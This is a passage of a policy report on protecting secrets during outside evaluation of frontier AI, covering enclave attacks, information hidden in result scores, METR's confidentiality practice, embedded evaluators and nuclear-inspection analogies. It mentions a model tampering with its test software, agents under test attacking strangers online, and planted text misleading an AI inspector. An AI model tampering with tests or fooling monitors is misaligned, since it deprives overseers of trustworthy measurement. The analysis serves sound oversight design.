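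AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside what the product is meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. This is reasonable for a bank that rents space in a guarded data centre and worries mainly about other customers or a dishonest administrator working remotely.

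It is much less reassuring for frontier weights. The research institute RAND has proposed five security levels for protecting them, and the top two are for models that sophisticated state hackers might try to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that at these levels RAND wants enclaves protected against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their products don't offer this protection, so a developer would have to secure the hardware with locks, guards and cameras.

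Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same audit on several makes of enclave increases confidence in the result but reduces confidence in the audit's secrecy. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking each of three makes. If the two sides accept a result only when all three agree, the chance of a forgery is 0.1 per cent. But breaking even one make would expose the weights, and the chance of that is about 27 per cent.

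### Who holds the machine

Because the 2025 attacks need physical access, the choice of building affects which side is more exposed.

For preventing capability leaks, the developer's building is clearly a better place for the machine than the evaluator's. The weights are in no more danger there than before. At the evaluator's site, a dishonest employee or a burglar could try to steal them, and the developer could never recover them after a theft. The evaluator does take on risk when the developer hosts the machine, because the developer could read the questions or forge the result. But leaked questions are easier to deal with than leaked weights, since the evaluator can write new questions.

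The usual compromise is to use a cloud company that belongs to neither side. Trask and colleagues say that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. TEE.fail makes this claim look too strong, because someone with physical access to the machine doesn't need the chip maker's help. In Google's pilot, the developer also owned the cloud, and the machine relied on an Intel enclave and an H100, the kind of combination that TEE.fail defeated. AVERI was therefore relying on Google's conduct as well as on cryptography, though nobody has suggested that Google tampered with anything.

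A developer can reduce the risk by accepting attestation reports only from particular machines in a building it has checked. Otherwise a thief could extract a key from any genuine chip, perhaps one bought for the purpose, and use it to impersonate an enclave. The researchers behind an earlier attack, quoted in the forum post, similarly recommend against letting "arbitrary entities" run trusted machines.

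### Leaks through approved results

Even with perfect hardware, a result leaves the enclave, and someone can hide information in it. A program limited to simple arithmetic, which can't open a network connection, can still encode what it finds in the model in the digits of a score. A score between 0 and 1 with four decimal places can take about 10,000 values, so it can carry roughly 13 bits of information.

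Thirteen bits are too few to steal a model's weights, and the limits on outgoing data discussed earlier would stop anyone from collecting enough of them. But a single score might be enough to reveal the model's width or its number of layers, since each is just one number. To protect small facts like these, the developer has to read and understand the evaluator's code, which it can't fully do if the evaluator has redacted key parts.

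Repeated tests can also leak information about the questions. If a developer can submit any number of versions of a model, it can keep the one that scores best without seeing the test. MINT Research reports that Meta tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 equally good versions each answer 500 questions and have a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right. The standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 4 points too high. An enclave would certify that score as genuine, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how many runs to allow and which ones count.

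Secrecy can also hide misuse. If an evaluator sends encrypted prompts to a model with its safeguards off and takes the answers out of the enclave, the developer can't tell whether the prompts were a test or a request for help with a real attack. Grading the answers inside the enclave and releasing only the score avoids this, but then nobody can read an odd answer and work out what happened.

### Investigations that change direction

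Enclaves suit tests whose questions and grading are fixed in advance. They are much less suitable for exploratory work, because both sides have to approve every change to the code.

In OpenMined's 2024 trial, a single computation took 28 minutes, and people spent about 27 of them preparing and approving it. At that rate, a researcher who changed the code 30 times a day would need more than 13 hours of preparation and approval. Real reviews would probably take longer, because the trial used public files and everyone was already on the call. Charnock and colleagues list needing all parties online at once as an operational burden. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing.

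One way around this is to approve a general tool instead of each test. If the approved program accepts any prompt, the evaluator can change its questions freely without a new review. Pour Demain's design extends the idea to the model's internals. It offers a limited set of operations, such as recording activations or altering them as the model runs, and controls what data can leave. This would make exploratory work much more practical, but a more flexible tool can also leak more information, and the developer would know less about what the evaluator will do when approving it.

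AI agents are also harder to test this way because many tests need software tools, simulated networks or the internet. All of these would have to be inside the enclave or communicate with it through a narrow, approved channel. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cybersecurity tests safer, because a model that tampered with its test software would change the measurement and stop the machine. But the machine they describe measures software as it loads, and they also warn that someone could alter the code afterwards. A model could do the same unless the machine kept measuring the software during the test.

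### Linking the tested model to the one in use

An attestation report can show that a model with a certain hash got a certain score, but not that customers are using that model, so the developer could still sell a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues propose to close this gap by running the public service in enclaves too. After the audit, the enclave publishes the model's hash and score in a public log. When the developer loads a model to serve customers, another enclave computes its hash and stops if it doesn't match the published one. Each reply to a customer comes with a signed statement linking the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply. The customer could take this statement to a regulator if the model did something it shouldn't.

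The match has to be exact. Any further training, even to fix a trivial fault, changes the hash, so the new version needs a new audit or a rule for carrying over the old result. Schnabl and colleagues also allow a developer to audit a compressed version and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed version came from the full one. But their compressed model scored several points lower on general knowledge, so such an audit could miss an ability that only the full model has. Filters and hidden instructions also affect what customers see, and the signed statement doesn't cover them unless the audit did.

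Developers may build much of the necessary hardware for other reasons. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services by mid-2027, mainly to keep users' conversations private. Attaching audit results to such a service would be much easier than building one for auditors alone, but the results would cover only the models that customers use. A developer's staff may use a stronger, unreleased model for months, and an evaluator would know about it only if the developer disclosed it or gave access to its internal records.

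## How do today's evaluators protect what they are shown?

An auditor has to read a developer's internal records to check them, and no interface or enclave can protect information the auditor has already read. Keeping it secret then depends on the auditor's habits and employer. METR has described its own precautions in some detail, and they address careless talk as much as hacking.

### METR's confidentiality rules

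METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, by who is allowed to know it. The levels cover information about METR's funding and its relationships with developers, as well as the models it tests. At the most restricted end, only the researchers working on an evaluation are allowed to know which developer supplied the model, what the model can do and when the testing will happen.

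METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in the conversation know which model it is, and they call its developer "the playful-panda lab". Someone who broke into METR's chat system would see the codenames and have to work out which models and developers they referred to. METR also makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code for each evaluation. Only the people on that evaluation can open the copy, query the model or read its answers.

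The policy warns staff about ways they could accidentally reveal confidential information. A calendar entry might show a developer's name on the screen outside a meeting room, or a researcher might bet on a prediction market about a release date they already know. Denials can also reveal information, because if staff freely said which models they did not have, refusing to answer about another model would imply that they had it.

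Under METR's policy, staff may repeat published facts about a developer but should avoid remarks such as "no lab is close to doing this". If someone who has seen several unreleased models said this, they would reveal something about all of them. In one-to-one training, new employees practise with a colleague who plays someone asking awkward questions. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

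It has a second scheme for the data that developers share. METR divides this data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

- published results and transcripts;
- unpublished results from public models, and the keys to those models;
- results from private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to unreleased models or to models without their usual safeguards;
- information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

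METR puts the last two categories behind internal barriers and tries not to slow down researchers who need only the first two. The ranking suits an organisation that has promised to keep its clients' secrets, but it does not reflect how dangerous a capability leak would be. A release date ranks above a key to a model with its safeguards off, although a thief could do far more harm with the key. The scheme also depends on people filing material correctly. METR's exposed transcripts belonged to the third category but were stored in a database meant for the second.

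METR's technical controls are fairly conventional. Staff log in with FIDO2 credentials, which a fake login page can't capture and reuse as it could a password. Most services accept logins only from approved computers, which run only approved programs. Requests to restricted models must pass through METR's private network and then an internal gateway that checks whether they are authorised. Some documents open only on approved machines. A central system searches the logs for odd behaviour and escalates any alert that nobody has resolved within 12 hours.

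METR says this description was accurate on 17 February 2026. The following month, attackers took a key from a researcher's personal server, where few of these controls applied. Since the theft, METR has shortened the life of its credentials and started logging more database activity, which should help if a similar mistake happens again. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an outside accountant judges whether an organisation's controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type II report would also test whether the controls had worked over a period of months.

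### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can leave most of the sensitive material there. METR tried this in early 2026, when its researcher David Rein worked inside Anthropic, testing the systems that monitor AI agents for weaknesses that AI models could exploit. He found several new vulnerabilities. METR gave Anthropic the full 26-page report, but only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version (METR, 2026).

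The larger arrangement began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. That rule guards against leniency, but an evaluator with shares in a rival would be a greater leak risk because they could profit from a leak.

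OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments, which Mowshowitz sets out by quoting the company's terms. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems |
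| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, old transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

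(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model gets a reward for good results.)

The pilots at OpenAI also have time limits. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, or two person-years of exposure to OpenAI's methods. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December, with a broader assessment planned for early 2027. Six METR staff at Anthropic would accumulate as much exposure as Apollo's team every four months for as long as they stayed.

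Transluce has published the most detailed account of its working conditions. Its staff use devices that OpenAI provides, at OpenAI's offices, and take no payment. OpenAI approves each person beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can ask to see things outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

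All of this limits what could leak, and much of it also limits what Transluce can find out. The screening is an exception because it hardly weakens the check, provided OpenAI uses it to keep out security risks and not people who ask difficult questions.

OpenAI also has a protocol for what assessors learn by talking to its employees. Apollo Research cannot publish something an employee said unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule doesn't limit what Apollo's staff learn from these conversations, and talking to an engineer is probably the quickest way to pick up know-how.

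OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These seem most useful with Goodfire. By studying one developer's unreleased models, Goodfire could learn how to improve software that it could also sell to that developer's rivals, without anyone breaking a promise. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

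### Government testers

Government institutes can rely on criminal law. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose company trade secrets they learned through their work. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The Act covers employees of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants, and the institute's job adverts list government security checks as a requirement. Britain's rules on outside appointments can make the most senior officials wait up to two years before taking a job that raises a conflict of interest.

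Vetting can reveal a candidate's debts or foreign ties, and the threat of prison should discourage anyone tempted to sell what they know. Neither prevents mistakes in a test's design. In July 2026, agents that the institute's staff were testing attacked strangers on the internet, though the staff were presumably well vetted.

A government tester also works for a state that may want the capability for itself. If a state tests whether an unreleased model can break into networks, its intelligence agencies would like to know how the model does it. This may not matter much to a developer worried about criminals or foreign spies, but it would matter more to a developer from another country.

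### Can a small nonprofit match its clients' security?

RAND's five security levels are the usual yardstick. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines each level by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
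| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Others have since adopted RAND's scale. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses it to recommend stronger protection for model weights as models gain more dangerous abilities. RAND designed the levels for weights, so they fit an evaluator imperfectly. METR, for example, mostly holds keys, transcripts and documents, which are easier to steal than a terabyte of weights.

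Still, the scale gives a sense of the gap. The thief who took METR's key in March was roughly the kind of attacker that level 2 should stop, though the theft is little evidence of how well METR guards sensitive material. At the other end of the scale, a level 5 attacker could spend about 14 times as much on a single operation as METR raised in commitments for all its work in the six months to August 2026 (around $71 million).

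Small organisations also struggle to monitor their systems around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least five full-time staff once holidays and illness are counted. Besides its head of security and its outside consultants, METR planned to hire one full-time security engineer. This is a reasonable team for a research nonprofit, but it is too small for constant monitoring. A small organisation does have fewer employees to deceive or bribe, fewer computers to update, and usually much less worth stealing. But it seems very unlikely that METR could defend a copy of frontier weights against a determined state. RAND thought in 2024 that even the developers could not reach security level 5 without help from national security agencies.

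People worried about outside access often make a weakest-link argument: an attacker will steal a secret from whichever holder is easiest to break into. If breaking into the developer costs $10 million and breaking into the evaluator costs $10,000, an attacker needs only $10,000 to get the secret, however much the developer spends on its own defences.

The argument is correct about anything that both organisations hold. On-site work, which GovAI favours partly for its security, means that both hold much less, because the documents stay on the developer's systems. If a METR researcher reads a training log on an Anthropic laptop in Anthropic's office, a hacker who breaks into METR will not find the log. The developer can also monitor that laptop as it does its other laptops.

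Working on site doesn't protect everything an evaluator holds. METR still runs many of its tests from its own systems, and draft reports and notes may travel between the evaluator's office and the developer's. A foreign intelligence service can also approach evaluators at home or through their personal phones. It can approach the developer's employees in the same way, and there are far more of them. Screening helps with both groups, though a developer knows its own staff better than it knows visiting evaluators.

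I expect on-site work to be the better arrangement for most sensitive records, but only if the developer monitors the visitors' computers without reading their private discussions of its conduct. Monitoring the computers conflicts with keeping those discussions private, and giving the evaluators a separate device for them seems worth the small extra risk.

### Know-how and memory

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, some people at METR now know things that would help a rival build better models.

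Redaction keeps sensitive facts out of a report, but the people who wrote it still remember them. When an evaluator leaves, the developer can take back the laptop and cancel the login, but the evaluator still knows which training approaches worked and which wasted months. Knowledge of failures is especially easy to pass on, since a brief warning could save a competitor an expensive experiment.

Honest people can leak know-how without realising it. Psychologists use the word cryptomnesia for mistaking a remembered idea for a new one. A researcher who read hundreds of internal documents two years ago may believe that an idea from one of them is their own.

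### One evaluator, several rivals

The risk grows when the same organisation works for competitors. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. They were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR wrote a private report for each company and let each approve which of its non-public information could be published.

An evaluator can leak information from one client to another just by asking a question. Suppose an evaluator sees one company use an unusual method for monitoring agents and then, trying to be thorough, asks the next company whether it does the same. The second company now knows that the method exists and that someone thought it worth asking about.

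In this example the leak might be good, because better monitoring makes both companies safer. But safety know-how is not always easy to separate from capability know-how. A technique that stops a model from cheating during training makes the model more trustworthy, and probably better at its work too.

Informal contact adds to the risk of leaks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. The same closeness makes it harder to keep four companies' secrets, so METR's warning to staff about inadequate soundproofing seems sensible.

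An evaluator could assign a separate team to each developer, so that its staff who work at Anthropic never work at OpenAI and can't carry questions from one to the other. But with six people for each of four developers, it would need 24 specialists, and someone senior would probably still read all four teams' drafts. Full separation would also lose much of the benefit of having one evaluator, because only a person who has seen several developers' safeguards can tell one of them that its own are unusually weak.

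METR compromises by separating people by project while sharing its methods more widely. This seems about right for tests of a single model, since other teams rarely need the details of that model, but it is harder to apply to a report that compares companies.

### Confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods

A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue an evaluator who leaks what they were shown. This deters evaluators who hope to keep working in a small field, and a breach would ruin an organisation that depends on developers' trust. However, a breach can be hard to prove. A downloaded file leaves a record, but if a rival starts using a similar training method, it can say that its own researchers thought of it, and often that will be true. A contract also won't deter a spy who plans to leave the country.

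A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between jobs that conflict. Before an evaluator joins the developer it has been checking, the wait protects the check, because evaluators may go easy on a future employer. Before an evaluator joins or examines a rival, the wait protects the developer's secrets by letting them go out of date. How well that works depends on how quickly the know-how loses its value. If it halves every $h$ months, the share left after $t$ months is

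$$2^{-t/h}.$$

A one-year wait leaves a quarter of the value of information with a half-life of six months, and about 71 per cent if the half-life is two years. Details of the latest training run may well have the shorter half-life, since new models appear so often. General lessons about which lines of research succeed could stay valuable much longer, and they are also the easiest to remember.

Employment law also limits these protections. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. An evaluation organisation can still decide not to assign someone to a rival's models for a year, or keep a departing employee on paid leave for a period. Both measures cost money and take scarce people out of the field, while GovAI wants continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter.

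### A leak by a bank examiner

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks they supervise. Banks have had resident examiners for decades, under confidentiality rules that carry criminal penalties, but examiners have still leaked confidential information.

In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a former examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A friend who still worked at the New York Fed passed him confidential documents, and he used such material when he advised a bank for Goldman that he had helped to supervise. The New York Fed had barred him from working for that bank until the following year, but Goldman assigned him to it. After he shared a confidential document with colleagues, Goldman reported the matter and dismissed him. He and his friend pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Goldman paid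 $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016.

So a restriction on the examiner's next job failed because his new employer did not apply it properly. A developer that relies on cooling-off periods is similarly trusting its competitors' managers to enforce them. The case also came to light because there were documents. If the examiner had used only what he remembered about the bank to give better advice, his colleagues might have attributed the advice to his skill.

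One case can't show how often examiners leak. The bank documents in that case helped Goldman advise one client, whereas a leaked AI training recipe could help a rival build something dangerous. The American rule on examiners' next jobs is mainly meant to prevent favours. It bars senior examiners for a year from working for a bank they have recently examined, but lets them join that bank's competitors. An AI developer worried about its know-how spreading would be more concerned to keep examiners from joining its competitors.

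### AI inspectors with erasable memory

Some researchers have proposed having an AI system read the material and then erasing what it learned. Reading a document does not change a language model's weights. The information from the document exists only in the text the model is working on, the calculations stored alongside that text and any notes the model has saved. Deleting these returns the model to exactly the state it was in before, which is impossible with a human inspector.

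The idea has roots in the sale of information. A buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it, and has no reason to pay afterwards. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman et al., 2024) studies AI agents that examine information for a buyer and forget whatever the buyer decides not to purchase. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov et al., 2025) suggests using a capable model more broadly, as a go-between that receives both sides' secrets, keeps nothing and gives out only an agreed result.

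An AI inspector could run in a secure enclave on an AI developer's premises. It would read training records and internal logs, answer questions that both sides had agreed on, and lose its memory when the enclave shut down. It could also read far more than people can. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents, and a person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to get through them.

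The two sides would first have to agree on a model. If the developer supplies it, the evaluator has to worry that it will be lenient. If a rival supplies it, the rival's weights have to enter the developer's building, where they could leak to the developer. An open model avoids both problems but may be less capable than the systems it is inspecting. Any of these models could also be misled by text that the developer, or one of its models, had planted in the records.

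Erasing an AI inspector's memory makes its mistakes harder to investigate. Nobody can ask it six months later why it ignored a suspicious log, though a fresh copy could read the same records if the developer had kept them unaltered. A free-text report on what went wrong in training might also contain the know-how that the erasure was meant to protect, but a "yes" or "no" alone gives the evaluator little reason to believe it. A person who checks the answer against the evidence will remember what they saw.

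A mixed arrangement looks more practical. The AI inspector reads everything and picks out the passages relevant to the agreed questions. A few human evaluators then read those passages on the developer's machines, along with a random sample of the rest to check for anything the inspector missed. The humans would still leave knowing some of the material, but it might be fifty pages of a training record instead of the whole record.

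## How do nuclear inspectors check plants without spreading the technology?

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. Enrichment plants raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, connected by pipes into groups called cascades. An operator who rearranges the pipes can use the same machines to make bomb material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore have to check how a plant uses its centrifuges, but the centrifuges' design would help anyone who wanted to build a bomb.

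In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, saw centrifuge designs meant for the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. He took the designs to Pakistan, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An inspector with the same access could have done the same damage.

### Counting uranium

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Their agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153. Inspectors aim to detect in good time if a state diverts enough material for a weapon.

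The basic method is bookkeeping. The operator records the uranium that enters and leaves each part of the plant, and measures what is there at regular intervals. Inspectors check the records and measurements, then calculate the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + R - S) - E$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the beginning, $R$ is what the plant received, $S$ is what it shipped and $E$ is the measured stock at the end. Suppose an empty plant receives 100 tonnes of natural uranium and ships 9.7 tonnes enriched to 5 per cent. It should have about 90.3 tonnes left, at 0.25 per cent. The uranium-235 has to balance too: 711 kilograms go in, 485 leave in the product and 226 stay in the remainder. Inspectors can check both balances by weighing cylinders and sampling their contents, without seeing a centrifuge.

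But the books cover only the uranium that the operator declares. If the operator brought in an unrecorded cylinder, enriched its contents and took the product away, the declared material would still balance. To rule this out, inspectors need some way to check the hall that contains the cascades.

### What the agency may ask for, and who may ask

*Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a chapter in a briefing book on the treaty, reprints the model agreements. The 1972 model requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It can give specific information to its staff and its Board of Governors, a group of member states, as far as the work requires. It can also publish summaries of the material under inspection if the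 Board and the states concerned agree.

The IAEA may ask for only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers part of a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study it on the state's premises, provided they can come back and look again. An IAEA guide for designers of enrichment plants suggests keeping such documents in a store that both sides have sealed, which prevents the agency from taking the design away and the state from secretly altering it between visits.

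The state can also reject individual inspectors. Before appointing one, the agency gives the government the person's name, nationality and qualifications. A state that keeps refusing may have to answer to the Board. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core team working there. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented. The veto may keep out a spy, but a government can also use it to remove an inspector who knows its plants too well.

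During a visit, the host may send escorts, as long as they don't delay the inspectors. Inspectors may not operate any equipment, and on routine visits they may go only to agreed points in the plant. The agreement even limits how much time they can spend there. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is

$$100 + 0.4E,$$

where $E$ is the plant's annual throughput or its stock, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, this unit is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A very large plant might ship 540 tonnes a year at 5 per cent. Counting only that product, $E$ is $540{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 1{,}350$, and the limit is 640 inspector-days. Six METR employees working full time at Anthropic would spend about 1,400 days there in a year, more than twice as many.

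The agency's staff have their own duty of secrecy. Under its older inspection rules, from the 1960s, they may disclose a secret only to the director general and to colleagues the director general has authorised to know it. They also have legal immunity for their official acts, so a host government can't arrest an inspector as a spy for taking an unwelcome measurement. But immunity makes leaks harder to punish. Unless the director general waives it, the host may have to rely on the agency to discipline its employee.

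### Managed access

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited. The agency had concentrated on material that states declared, and it had few powers to look for anything else. The 1997 Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) extended those powers. It was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

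Under the protocol, inspectors can visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there, they can give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

These visits expose more of a state's secrets, so Article 7 lets the state ask for managed access, meaning arrangements that protect commercial secrets or information that would help somebody build a weapon. The arrangements must still let the agency do what it needs to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

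Suppose inspectors want to know whether a company has been handling uranium in a workshop full of secret machinery. The company could cover the machines, clear the desks and switch off the screens before the inspectors walk through with a radiation detector and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. If the covers hid something large enough to matter, the inspectors could ask to take measurements through them or look under one chosen at random. The company could keep its designs secret, but it couldn't use that secrecy as a reason to leave the inspectors' question unanswered.

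Article 15 requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" for confidential information. The regime must include principles and measures for handling the information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches and alleged breaches. The protocol leaves the classification of documents to the regime, which the Board must approve and periodically review.

Some governments add their own limits. American law, for example, excludes research data, pricing and personnel records from these inspections unless the protocol requires them. Such a rule does little harm when inspectors are looking for uranium, but if a future AI treaty copied it, inspectors could have trouble finding out how a developer trained a model.

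### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

The hardest argument over secrecy concerned the cascade halls. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses released government papers to show that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach to safeguarding centrifuge plants for more than a decade. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview published by the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official says the plant at Almelo refused inspectors' requests to go in. According to the official, inspectors could do useful work outside the plant, but this work gave no assurance that the operator was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

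In November 1980 the six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) began a joint project to settle the matter. The IAEA and Euratom, which inspects nuclear plants for the European Community, also took part.

The operators worried about commercial rivals as well as would-be bomb makers. A visitor to a cascade hall can see the size of the machines, how many there are and how the pipes connect them. Even the number of machines can help a competitor judge how good the design is. If a cascade has a known capacity of 50,000 units of enrichment work a year and the visitor counts 1,000 machines, each machine does 50 units a year.

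The inspectors needed only to confirm that the hall had no undeclared points for feeding in or drawing off gas, that no unexplained pipes left it, and that nobody had rearranged the cascades to make highly enriched uranium. None of these checks required knowing what was inside a centrifuge.

Inspectors could have stayed out of the hall and measured everything that went in or out. The 1972 model allows a state to request a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step. But inspectors would have had to be sure that they knew about every opening, and they could not have seen a change to the pipes inside. Frequent free access would have let them check both, but it would also have shown them too much of the technology.

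The project chose what it called limited-frequency unannounced access. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that it reached this conclusion after two and a half years of intensive study. A visit works roughly like this:

1. Inspectors arrive without telling the plant beforehand which day they will come.
2. Escorts take them into the hall along an agreed route, which lets them see the pipes they need to check while keeping sensitive equipment out of sight.
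3. They compare the pipes and valves with the declared design and look for anything new.
4. They measure the gas in selected pipes with a device that gives a pass or fail result on its enrichment.

The agency must give a week's notice of ordinary routine inspections at such a plant, though the 1972 model lets it make some of them unannounced. According to the IAEA guide, the unannounced inspections take place several times a year, in addition to an annual stocktake and other inspections, usually monthly, that check the flow of uranium. The guide recommends curtains and covers only where keeping inspectors away from a location can't protect the secret.

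*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* lists the pass-or-fail measurement among the project's conclusions. This measurement resembles the information barriers that researchers later designed for checking warheads. The project also aimed to apply the same approach to every country with the technology, which mattered commercially because no operator would have to reveal more than its rivals.

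The compromise was hard to reach because Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which jointly owned the Almelo enterprise, disagreed about how much to show. According to Walker, by late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the inspectors. Walker nevertheless thinks the partnership was worth the trouble, partly because joint ownership makes it harder for one country to misuse a plant.

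### How much can a few visits catch?

Random timing makes a small number of visits more useful. Suppose inspectors make six unannounced visits a year, on independently chosen days, and an operator needs 30 days to rearrange a cascade, make bomb material and put everything back. The chance that at least one visit falls in that period is

$$1 - \left(\frac{335}{365}\right)^6 \approx 40\%.$$

An operator who knew the inspection dates could work between visits with no risk of being caught. With 12 random visits, the chance of catching the operation rises to 64 per cent. If the operation took only ten days, the chance with six visits would be about 15 per cent.

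Inspectors may still find evidence after an operator has put every pipe back. Since 1996 the agency has taken samples from surfaces in cascade halls, where tiny particles can reveal uranium enriched to a higher level than the operator declared.

Speed is a bigger problem at modern plants. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) models a plant big enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. Once its operator had rearranged all the cascades and the gas flow had settled, the plant could turn a month's stock of reactor fuel into enough uranium for about 13 bombs in three days. A sample that reached a laboratory the following week would be too late to prevent this.

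Goldston and colleagues recommend adding instruments that work while inspectors are away. One kind, mounted on a main pipe outside the cascade hall, measures the radiation from uranium-235 and the pressure and temperature of the gas, so the agency can calculate the enrichment. Others could weigh cylinders or detect the gas that escapes when someone cuts into a pipe. An operator might still defeat several of them by announcing that part of the plant was closed for maintenance, so inspectors would have to be able to go and look. They also want very few false alarms, because each one could lead to an expensive visit.

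### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The best-known abuse of an inspection body involved the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work. Iraq hid weapons and documents, so the commission needed help from foreign intelligence services to find them. Governments also lent it many of its staff.

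Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spying. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on the commission's teams. Later press reports said that equipment hidden in the commission's remote monitoring system had collected Iraqi military communications for the United States without the commission's knowledge.

The inspectors had left Iraq the previous month, just before American and British air strikes, and the commission never returned. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new body that employed its own staff instead of borrowing people from governments.

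This espionage gathered information that could help a foreign government attack Iraq. It did not spread Iraq's weapons technology, so it was not the kind of capability leak that worries AI developers. A confidentiality rule did little to stop the spies because they answered to someone other than the commission. AI inspectors on loan from a rival's security service would raise the same problem, even if they never accessed a model's weights.

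### Bomb designs in Iraq and Libya

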